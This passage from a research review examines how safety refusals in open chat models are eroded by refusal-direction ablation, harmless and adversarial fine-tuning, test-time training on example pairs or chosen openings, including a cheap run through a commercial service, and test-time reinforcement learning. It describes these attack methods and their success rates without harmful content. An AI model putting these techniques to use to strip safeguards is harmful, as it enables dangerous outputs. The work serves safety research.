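Removing the component along r from every layer made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might cause strain. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

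A permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. The edit has rank one, which means it changes each table of weights by the product of one column and one row. It left scores on most general tests almost unchanged. A LoRA adapter also makes low-rank changes, usually of rank higher than one, so even a small adapter can represent an edit that removes refusals. This does not show that ordinary gradient steps find that edit. Arditi and colleagues caution that r may stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

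More recent studies have found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing details and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording and style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety.

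*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other revisions to the original account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured just before the answer. A model's activations can therefore represent a request as harmful even when the model answers it.

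### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Zhao's distinction allows a direct test of what harmless fine-tuning does. Cao and colleagues tested the 138 fine-tuned models described earlier with probes, simple linear classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

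At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version. A harmful request scored above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where refusals had survived. The scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed the same.

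The separation was smaller in runs where compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, it had already halved after 25 of 200 steps. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for the length of a request, which is unrelated to harm. Its separation also shrank at that last token, to 58% where refusals had weakened and 72% where they hadn't. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs this position in general, but the harmfulness probe tracked the loss of refusals much more closely. The evidence is still correlational, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

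Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model they had safety-trained on 100 harmless examples, then translated each layer's activations into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusing words still rose through the layers, but those for complying words rose earlier and higher. They also copied activations from one version of the model into the other and found that the answer switched between refusal and compliance mainly in the final layers. Cao and colleagues' probes began to diverge earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, so it is unsettled where the damage starts.

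Guo and colleagues also report that refusals became 11.2 times more sensitive to changes in the final layer's weights after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They attribute the fragility of refusals to this increase, but they measured it after the damage, so it may partly be a consequence. A model's gradients tend to be larger for text to which it assigns low probability, and fine-tuning had already made refusals improbable. Their repair experiments are easier to interpret. Giving the model a fixed refusing opening halved the attack success rate without any change to the weights, so the model had kept what it needed to continue a refusal.

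### Refusal circuits

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refusal circuits, which are small sets of a model's units that can produce refusals even when all other units of the same type are switched off. It found one in each of three base models, using less than 1% of the units searched. The Llama-3-8B base model refused 48% of a set of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the other units of that type were switched off, and none when the circuit was switched off. Switching off the same number of random units did much less damage, which is evidence that the circuit helps cause refusals.

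But these circuits are not unique. Independent searches of the same model found circuits that could each produce refusals alone but shared only 26% of their units. Yu and colleagues also followed one circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit they had found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, so the circuit drifts while safety training strengthens refusals. The experiment did not test whether it drifts the same way when later updates weaken them.

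These results make it unlikely that refusals depend on one fixed set of units. They are consistent with refusals depending on a single effective direction, because many different units can contribute to it.

### Adding up the updates

The gradient account asks how much a given update changes the probability of a given answer. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, write the answer for a series of updates as

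log p(y | x; θ_T) − log p(y | x; θ_0) ≈ Σ ⟨Δθ_t, ∇ log p(y | x; θ_0)⟩

Here x is the request plus any earlier conversation, y is a possible answer, and Δθ_t is the change that update t makes to the weights. The inner product is positive when the update moves the weights in a direction that makes y more probable. This first-order approximation treats the gradient as constant, so it becomes less accurate as the weights move further.

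A plain gradient step on some text moves the weights along the gradient of that text's log-probability. If the text is a harmful answer y, the step changes y's log-probability, to first order, by the learning rate times the squared length of that gradient, which can't be negative. The change is large when y was improbable, which helps explain why training on harmful answers undoes refusals so quickly. Other harmful answers often begin with similar words, so part of the increase carries over to them.

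The sign of the inner product is less obvious if the text is only a question. Hu and colleagues found that training a model on an ordinary question nearly always made the correct answer more probable, but they expect this only when the question and answer are closely related in meaning. They also measured whole batches of question-answer pairs, so the inner product may have been negative for individual pairs more often than their figure suggests.

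For a harmful request, both a refusal and a compliant answer match the question, and an update may make both more probable. What matters is the log-odds of complying, the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. Its change is approximately

Σ ⟨Δθ_t, ∇ log p(comply | x) − ∇ log p(refuse | x)⟩

An update weakens the refusal only if it helps complying more than refusing. He and colleagues' score for harmless training examples makes the same comparison by subtracting one side from the other, and it stopped working without the subtraction. Hu and colleagues' result doesn't show which side gains more, because their questions had no refusals to compare. Feng and colleagues expected that training on a sequence of questions leading up to a harmful request would favour compliance, and most of the effect disappeared when they trained on other text instead.

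### A worked example

Suppose a model either complies with a request or refuses it, and its log-odds of complying are −4, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. Suppose also that each update adds 1 to the log-odds and that repeated samples are independent.

| Updates | Log-odds | Complies on one try | Complies at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 38% |
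| 2 | −2 | 12% | 72% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 96% |
| 5 | +1 | 73% | Over 99.9% |

Each update shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the effect on behaviour is uneven. After two updates the model still refuses 88% of the time, but someone who can ask ten times will probably get an answer. A test that samples one answer per request would show the attack success rate (ASR) rising by about ten percentage points, while ASR@10 would rise by 55.

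Real steps and samples are less regular than this. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with harmful answers, the attack success rates convert to log-odds of about −4.2, −1.2, +1.2 and +2.0 after zero, two, four and six steps. The average gain was about 1.5 per step over the first two steps, 1.2 over the next two and 0.4 over the last two. The comparison is rough because a success rate is the share of requests that succeed, not the probability that any one request will. Requests also differ in how often they succeed, so ten tries help less than the table implies.

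Longer training can also make the approximation fail entirely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers harmless updates that start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, so that the first-order effect is zero. It argues that the curvature of the loss still bends the path towards those directions, and that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Twice the training would then do 16 times the damage, and an eighth of the training would do almost none. In Cao and colleagues' runs, however, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the steps. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the theorem concerns a loss rather than a compliance rate, but the early rise suggests that instruction data pushes towards compliance from the start.

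### Which account predicts harm from harmless text?

The token-depth account works best when harmless training data contains willing answers, because these make agreeable openings more probable. Limiting how much training could change the first five tokens removed most of the damage from training on dialogue summaries and database queries. The account explains less when the training text is only a question, since there is no opening to imitate.

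Directions and circuits show where the damage appears, but they don't identify which data will cause it. A small structure is easy to disturb, but a random disturbance could make a model refuse more instead of less. The probes come closest to a useful measurement because they detect the change where the answer begins, but they can do so only after the update has been run.

Only the gradient account offers a way to predict in advance how much damage each piece of text will do, and the results are mixed. He and colleagues used it to find the harmless examples that did the most damage. Guo and colleagues found that examples broke refusals to a similar degree whether they conflicted strongly with safety training, conflicted weakly or were chosen at random. They conclude that gradient conflict can cause the damage but isn't necessary for it. Their runs changed all the model's weights over about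 25 steps, which may have moved the weights too far for gradients taken at the start to be a good guide. Those gradients should be a better guide for one or two small updates to an adapter, which many methods of learning during use make.

### Which account predicts that larger models resist?

None of these explanations implies that size alone protects a model's refusals. The token-depth account depends on how a model was trained. The refusal direction exists in both small and large models, and Arditi and colleagues' weight edit had an attack success rate of 79.2% on Qwen 7B and 78.0% on Qwen 72B. Llama-2 70B did hold up better than Llama-2 7B, with success rates of 4.4% and 22.6%, but most of that protection came from Llama-2's standard system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Without the prompt, the rates rose to 62.9% for the 70B model and 79.9% for the 7B model.

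The evidence that larger models resist weight updates comes mainly from Antonelli and colleagues, who trained adapters on two sizes of Qwen3. After one step on the harmful prompt alone, ASR@10 rose from 0% to 16% in the 8-billion-weight model, while the 32-billion-weight model never exceeded its starting 2%. When the training data was example pairs with willing openings, the larger model was slower to give way but did not hold out:

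| Steps on example pairs | ASR@10, Qwen3 8B | ASR@10, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 8% |
| 5 | 100% | 78% |

The gradient account can explain this pattern if each step added less to the larger model's log-odds. Example pairs push directly towards compliance, so enough steps would still overcome the refusal. The push from a prompt alone may be too weak or may point the wrong way. But the smaller push could come from the training settings, because Antonelli and colleagues adapted the settings for their larger models from smaller ones and did not tune them separately.

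Cao and colleagues applied the same training recipe to three sizes of Qwen3. Among the versions whose refusals weakened, compliance reached 23% to 34% with 8 billion weights, 13% to 36% with 14 billion and 13% to 22% with 32 billion. The largest model also kept the most separation between harmful and harmless requests. However, refusals weakened in nine of its 15 versions, compared with nine versions of the smallest model and seven of the middle one. The largest model that Antonelli and colleagues attacked, GPT-OSS with 120 billion weights, reached an ASR@10 of 86% after five steps on example pairs and 100% after ten.

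## Updates made for one answer and then discarded

For each harmful request, Antonelli and colleagues updated a model's weights with one to ten gradient steps, sampled ten answers, and then restored the original weights. They tested seven open chat models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. They trained adapters for all seven models and, for the five smallest, also ran versions that changed every weight.

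### What the model trained on

Before answering a harmful request x, the model trained on the request alone, on five example pairs, or on a chosen opening for its answer. The losses were:

Prompt alone: L = −log p(x; θ)

Example pairs: L = −Σ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summed over five pairs

Chosen opening: L = −log p(o | x; θ)

In the example pairs, each xᵢ is a harmful request from the same collection as the request under test, but never that request itself, and yᵢ is the start of a willing answer to xᵢ. The chosen opening, o, is the start of a willing answer to the request under test. These openings were about 10 to 20 tokens long and contained only agreement to the request and a restatement of it, so any harmful detail in the final answer came from the model.

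Training on the output o directly raises the probability of tokens that safety training had made improbable. When the model trains on example pairs instead, its willingness to comply has to carry over from other requests. The prompt alone contains no answer, and the gradient account doesn't predict whether training on it favours complying or refusing.

These set-ups differ in how closely they resemble ordinary test-time training. Few-shot methods already let users supply example pairs, and Akyürek and colleagues allow up to 250 training examples per task, so an attacker's five pairs would not be an unusual number. The chosen opening is a simplified stand-in for reinforcement learning during use. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, in which a 120-billion-weight model trains on a single scientific problem for 50 steps, with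 512 attempted solutions at each step. The method favours the attempts that score best and penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. Users of such a method would choose the problem and the scoring but not the wording of the answer, so the chosen-opening attack needs a service that gives them more control.

### Results across the seven models

The figures below are ASR@10, averaged over the seven models with adapters. Antonelli and colleagues report the averages in the first and last rows. For the rows between, where they give no average, it is calculated from their results for each model.

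| Steps | Prompt alone | Example pairs | Chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 13% | 43% | 54% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 7% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 6% | 90% | 89% |
| Each model's best step count | 17% | 95% | 93% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last row. Picking the best step count matters a great deal with the prompt alone, but hardly at all with example pairs or chosen openings, where five steps gave nearly the same averages.

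With the number of training steps that worked best for each model, about three quarters of all sampled answers complied after training on adversarial material (example pairs or a chosen opening), compared with 8% after training on the prompt alone.

The team tuned the training settings separately for each step count, usually with a lower learning rate in longer runs, so the rows don't show a single run as it gets longer. They tuned the settings for the chosen-opening attack and reused them for the other two, so the prompt-only and example-pair attacks might do better with settings of their own.

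### Text that an adversary chose

Example pairs did far more damage when the model was trained on them than when they were placed in the prompt. With the same five pairs in the conversation and no update, the average ASR@10 was 11%. Training on a single pair was often enough, with ASR@10 reaching 98% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for Qwen3 8B after five steps. Gemma 7B was more resistant, at 48% with one pair and 94% with five. Updating all the weights instead of a small adapter produced similar averages at the best step counts, so restricting updates to an adapter did not provide reliable protection.

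Larger models needed more steps. Llama 3 70B reached 10% after one step on example pairs, 28% after two and 94% after five. Qwen3 32B reached only 8% after two steps on example pairs, but 80% after two steps on a chosen opening. For this model, training on the request under test worked faster than training on other requests. Some of the larger models' resistance may come from the untuned settings noted earlier.

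Some of the sudden jumps have a similar explanation. Llama 3 8B went from 0% after one step on example pairs to 96% after two, but its one-step run also used a lower learning rate.

The attacks also worked on two other sets of requests. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, has 100 harmful requests, some taken from AdvBench. The research lab Transluce compiled 48 requests about illegal drugs, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the adapters' best step counts, example pairs gave an average ASR@10 of 86% on JailbreakBench and 96% on the Transluce set, and chosen openings gave 89% and 97%.

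The Transluce averages need careful reading because the two Qwen2.5 models already complied at least once with 83% and 90% of those requests before any update. The Llama models are more informative because both started at 2%. After training on example pairs, the 8-billion-weight model reached 90% and the 70-billion-weight model reached 98%.

Antonelli and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one kind of harmful request makes it comply with other kinds. They sorted the AdvBench requests into crime, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and violence, trained on five pairs from one category, and tested on all five categories. The training took five steps and changed every weight of four models with seven or eight billion weights each. Average ASR@10 was above 85% for almost every combination. Misinformation was the least effective category to train on, which the team connects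 to the softer refusals those requests originally receive.

Each category has only about ten requests on average, so the figure for any one combination is rough. Still, the breadth of the effect fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction in a model's activations can control many kinds of refusal. It also means that a filter for the most dangerous subjects could miss training pairs on a milder subject that weaken refusals on the dangerous ones.

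Combining updates with an ordinary jailbreak produced a smaller gain than the paper suggests. On Llama 3 8B, a known jailbreak made of a fixed template and an optimised string of extra tokens reached an ASR@10 of 68% with the weights unchanged. After one step on example pairs it reached 72%, or two more requests out of 50. The plain request stayed at 4% or below, so nearly all of the effect at one step came from the jailbreak. After five steps every version was close to 100%, so an attacker no longer needed the jailbreak.

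### Harmless requests

If updating simply made a model more willing to comply, the model should also refuse fewer harmless requests. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones. Antonelli and colleagues' results don't support their claim that refusals of these harmless requests fell consistently in every model as the number of steps increased.

The table gives the share of answers to harmless requests that a judge model counted as refusals, averaged over the seven models with adapters.

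| Steps | Prompt alone | Example pairs | Chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 14% | 26% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 19% |
| 5 | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 12% | 8% | 18% |

Training on a chosen opening left the average above its starting point at every step count. Individual models varied even more. With training on example pairs, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% after two steps, rose to 58% after five and fell to 16% after ten.

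Qwen3 8B's results are the hardest to explain. One update step on example pairs raised its refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 61%, while the share of harmful requests it answered on the same benchmark rose from 0% to 50%. A general shift towards compliance can't explain both changes. The model may have lost much of its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Or the update may have damaged its writing, and the judge may have counted some broken replies to harmless requests as refusals. The team checked that answers to attacks had real content, but describes no such check for replies to harmless requests.

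After five steps, the same model refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers in 82% of attempts on harmful requests. That result does look like general compliance. The most cautious reading is that adversarial updates reliably weaken refusals of harmful requests, while their effect on refusals of harmless requests depends on the model and the training settings.

### The attacks through a commercial service

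Antonelli and colleagues ran the experiments so far on their own machines. They then attacked Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, to test whether it would carry out the same updates. The table shows ASR@10 on the 50 AdvBench requests.

| Training text | GPT-OSS 120B, 5 steps | GPT-OSS 120B, 10 steps | Qwen3 8B, 5 steps | Qwen3 8B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
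| Prompt alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Example pairs | 86% | 100% | 56% | 2% |
| Chosen opening | 88% | 98% | 86% | 100% |

The team puts the cost of the attack at less than $2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who also used Tinker and GPT-OSS 120B, estimate about $500 for each run of their method for scientific problems. An attacker therefore needs only a small fraction of the training that a legitimate customer might buy.

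The success rates depended heavily on how the software carried out the updates. Runs of fewer than five steps failed on Tinker, although Qwen3 8B had reached 84% on the team's own machines after a single step on example pairs. Tinker offers fewer settings, and the team used one learning rate there for every step count. That may also explain why example pairs stopped working on Qwen3 8B between five and ten steps. If the longer run damaged the model's writing, its answers would have failed the check for real content.

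GPT-OSS is an open model, so anyone with enough hardware could train away its refusals without Tinker. The result matters because Tinker, a commercial service, ran the updates and did not stop them. The result is weaker evidence about closed models, whose providers may screen training data and filter answers.

Still, this result and those on seven other models and three sets of requests are strong evidence about training on material that an adversary chose. A service that trains on users' example pairs or answer text should expect refusals to fail within a few steps unless it has other safeguards, even if it restores the weights after every answer. Limiting the number of steps would be an awkward defence, because useful methods may need more steps than the attacks do.

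### Updating on the prompt alone

The evidence is much weaker when the model trains only on the request. Antonelli and colleagues conclude from the rise to 17% that test-time fine-tuning is "itself sufficient to erode safety alignment", and on their project page Antonelli and colleagues summarise the result as a rise of 13 percentage points. The results for each model give a more uneven picture:

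| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The 17% is the average of the highest updated figure in each row. Each row has four updated figures but only one baseline, so picking the highest would tend to raise the average by chance alone. The rise for Llama 3 70B from 4% to 8% is a difference of only two requests. Gemma's highest figure after updating was still below its baseline.

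Averages at a fixed step count are also closer to what would happen in a real service, since a provider would normally set the number of steps in advance. Those averages fall from 13% after one step to 6% after ten. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, describes the increase in attack success as consistent. That description is much more accurate when the model trains on the adversary's material than when it trains on the prompt alone.

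Chance does not explain everything, however. Qwen2.5 7B went from complying at least once with one request to doing so with 19, and the same pattern appeared on the other two test sets. These are the average ASR@10 figures for the prompt-only runs with adapters:

| Requests | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
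| JailbreakBench (100) | 5% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 9% |
| Transluce (48) | 30% | 46% | 42% | 29% | 26% |

On JailbreakBench, one step raised ASR@10 from 6% to 46% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0% to 29% for Qwen3 8B. On the Transluce requests, Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 19% to 85% after one step and fell to 0% after five. Qwen3 32B's rate barely changed on the other two sets but rose from 10% to 25% on the Transluce requests, or from five requests to twelve. Llama 3 70B's rate stayed close to its initial value on all three sets.

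Surprisingly, more training did less damage. One likely reason is that the longer runs used lower learning rates. Another is that repeated steps on one short text may have made the answers too poor to count as successful attacks. Hu and colleagues found that training on text a model already predicts very well may hurt its performance, and a prompt becomes that kind of text after a few steps.

Hu and colleagues' method, TLM, skips prompts that the model already predicts well, and it doesn't normally take several steps in a row on one prompt. The one-step results are therefore the closest to ordinary use, and on average they are also the worst for safety. But the one-step runs on the three smaller Qwen models, where refusals weakened most, used higher learning rates than Hu and colleagues used in any of their tests.

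In separate experiments, Feng and colleagues sent each model the same harmful request twelve times in one conversation and updated an adapter on it after each of the first eleven turns. ASR@10 over 100 requests stayed within two points of a frozen control for Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma 4 model, but for Llama-3.1-8B it was 26%, compared with 4% for the control. The updates lasted through the conversation, but each one used the same text, so the experiment is close to taking eleven steps on one prompt.

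The rise for Llama is about as large as the one Antonelli and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B after two and five steps. The large rises in the Qwen models did not reappear. For Qwen2.5-7B, ASR@10 was already 40% in the frozen control, so repeating the request got an answer fairly often even without an update.

Training on a harmful request alone can therefore weaken refusals in some models with up to eight billion weights, under some settings. It has had little effect on larger models, except on the Transluce requests, and none when done through Tinker. The experiments also don't show whether the harmful content of the request matters, because the team didn't test updating the model on unrelated text of similar length before asking the same question.

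All of these prompt-only runs used plainly worded requests. Antonelli and colleagues describe the attack as including prompts written to steer both the update and the answer, but they did not test any in these runs.

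## Reinforcement learning on unlabelled questions

Training on a prompt alone teaches a model to predict the user's words, so any effect on refusals is indirect. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) also needs only prompts, but it trains the model on its own answers to them. When the prompt is a harmful request, the model may refuse in some answers and comply in others, and the update can shift probability from one kind of answer to the other.

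### How the most common answer becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, designed the method for questions with short answers that software can compare, such as contest mathematics. For each question, the software goes through four steps:

1. It samples 64 answers from the current model and extracts the final result from each.
2. It takes the most common result as the label, a stand-in for the correct answer.
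3. It gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. It updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable, using 32 of the 64 answers to save computation.

The last step uses a policy gradient, which in simplified form is

θ′ = θ + η Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x; θ), where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation

Here yᵢ is one sampled answer to question x and rᵢ is its reward. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the answers to that question only. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If all the answers match, each gets the average reward and the question has no effect. The updates carry over from one question to the next, and the software goes through the whole set of questions 10 to 80 times, depending on how many there are.

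TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Early in training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This was because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, and so correctly earned no reward. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples on average, so a "majority" answer here need not account for more than half the samples.

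### A case with ten samples

A reply to a harmful request usually has no final result to extract. In the main safety experiments on TTRL, the software used the last token of such a reply as its label. The table gives the value of A for each kind of answer when a model answers one harmful request ten times and its refusals all end with the same token.

| Ten sampled answers | Winning label | A for each refusal | A for each harmful answer |
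|---|---|---|---|
| 7 refusals, 3 harmful answers | Refusal | +0.65 | −1.53 |
| 3 refusals, 7 harmful answers that end alike | Harmful answer | −1.53 | +0.65 |
| 3 refusals, 7 harmful answers that all end differently | Refusal | +1.53 | −0.65 |

The update strengthens refusals when they are in the majority. A minority of refusals can also win the vote if the harmful answers end in enough different ways. Three matching refusals are then enough to train the model to refuse a request it mostly complied with.

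He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one round of voting can move a model. They assume that training includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the model's current predictions. If a share p of the answers carry the winning label, fully optimising against that label would raise the share to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

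This adds 1/β to the log-odds of the winning label. With β = 1, refusals would go from 70% to 86% in the first row of the table, from 30% to 14% in the second and from 30% to 54% in the third. A single gradient step makes only part of that change, but each further round favours the same label. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the model converges on the label that led at the start, provided that this label stays in the lead and each update works as intended.

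Taking more samples makes the vote steadier but not safer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two possible labels and m votes, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's more probable label is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the probability of one of the labels. If a model complies 70% of the time and its harmful answers share a label, 64 votes would pick that label more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong but decisive majority can look highly reliable, so the software can't use the level of agreement to determine whether it is about to reward refusals or compliance.

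### Mathematics alone

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) measured how TTRL affects refusals in five small chat models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The models trained for 250 steps on AMC, a set of American school contest problems. The team then tested them on three sets of jailbreak prompts: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, and a set optimised to break Llama 3 8B. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

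After training on mathematics alone, the attack success rate (ASR) had changed by between −6 and +2 points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the ASR fell from 35% to 5%.

This fits the finding that reinforcement learning with known correct answers preserves refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also offers a theoretical reason. It shows that, for a given prompt, the change in the share of safe answers is at most

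|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here s is the probability that an answer is safe and g the probability that it earns the reward. If getting a sum right is unrelated to being safe, the covariance is zero. On a harmful request under TTRL, refusing may determine whether the answer earns the reward, so the covariance can be large. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it can't rule out side effects of maths training on other requests. It also assumes a penalty for drift, which Khattar and colleagues did not use. The ASR still stayed flat, so refusals seem to survive 250 steps of maths training without the penalty.

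### Adding harmful prompts

Next, the team mixed about 50 jailbreak prompts into the maths questions, or 6 for every 10 questions. A model would have been trained on each prompt an estimated 15 times in 250 steps. The table compares this mixture with the others on held-out prompts from JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | ASR before | Maths alone | Maths and harmful prompts | Maths and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
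| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Harmful prompts from the other two collections mostly had the same effect on held-out prompts of the same kind. Of the 15 rates, 13 fell and one stayed at 1%. The other rose from 82% to 94%, for Qwen2.5 1.5B on the set optimised against Llama.

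Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behaviour is already dominant. This fits the 12 combinations where the model mostly refused, since the compliance rate fell in 11 and was already at 1% in the other. It fits less well in the three combinations where the model mostly complied, all on the set optimised against Llama. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied more after training, but Llama 8B's compliance rate barely changed, from 90% to 88%, and Qwen2.5 0.5B's fell from 74% to 0%.

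The team's explanation for this imbalance, shown in the last row of the ten-sample table, is that refusals tend to end in stock phrases, so their labels match, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split the vote. This could account for the reversal in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but counts of how often the labels matched would make the case much stronger.

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that refusals are more uniform. It measured the entropy of four chat models' answers to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.48 per token for safe answers and 1.16 for harmful ones, and the other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The measure covers every token, so the pattern isn't limited to the last words of an answer.

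The effect still depends on the rule for extracting a label from each reply. In a variation, Khattar and colleagues gave an empty label to any reply without a number. Refusals and harmful answers without numbers then share a label, so the vote should no longer separate them. Yet ASR fell further in preliminary runs on Qwen2.5 1.5B. This may be because harmful answers contain numbers more often than refusals do, in quantities or numbered steps, which would leave refusals with the empty label and harmful answers with many different ones. The larger fall did not appear consistently across models and jailbreak collections. Because the result changes with the extraction rule, it is a weak basis for expecting TTRL to strengthen refusals in general.

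ASR counts only harmful answers, so it can fall even if the model doesn't refuse more often. Some of the trained models had begun to repeat stock text. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, for example, Llama 1B often called a maths question a classic problem with the answer 0. A model in that state may give few harmful answers because it gives few useful answers of any kind.

### Adding harmless prompts

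Replacing the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, instead raised the ASR in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. The rises of 11, 13 and 16 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 1B and Llama 3B are much larger than anything that training on maths alone produced on the same test. The other two rises are too small to be strong evidence. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rate ended at 25%, but it had already varied between 21% and 25% during training on maths alone.

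Khattar and colleagues suggest that the model earns rewards for following instructions and so becomes more likely to follow harmful ones. This resembles the damage that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can do, but the mechanism is less obvious here. A policy gradient compares answers to the same prompt. If all the answers to a harmless instruction comply, the rewards can't favour complying over refusing. They only favour answers that end in the most common last token. The vote may occasionally penalise a refusal or a hedged reply, or the update may disturb refusals for reasons unrelated to the reward. Training on the same instructions with random rewards would help separate these possibilities.

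Spillover of this kind also occurs within mathematics. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) observes that existing explanations of self-generated rewards consider each prompt separately, and it instead looks for errors shared across a whole batch. An explanation of the harmless-prompt result would probably also need to consider errors shared across a batch.

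This is the most worrying of the four findings for a service that learns from its traffic, because the problem can arise without an attacker. Such a service would normally receive a stream of maths questions and everyday requests.

### Joining a harmful request to a maths question

The team also wrote prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths question and asked for answers to both. Replies that deal with both parts can win the vote because they can contain the same number, while an outright refusal gets no reward. A filter that rewarded only numeric answers did not stop this.

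A workshop version of the study, by Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest figures. On held-out JailbreakV-28k prompts, the attack success rate rose from 23% to nearly 35% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from about 1% to 45% for Llama 8B, the largest increase in the study.

Both results depended on the source of the harmful requests in the prompts. Llama 8B had trained on requests from the set optimised against it. When the requests came from JailbreakV-28k instead, its ASR rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its usual level. That fits the amplification account, since the model complied with most requests from the optimised set and refused nearly all of those from JailbreakV-28k. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed the opposite pattern, in that its ASR rose after training with requests from JailbreakV-28k, most of which it refused, but not with requests from the set it mostly answered.

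### The cost in mathematics

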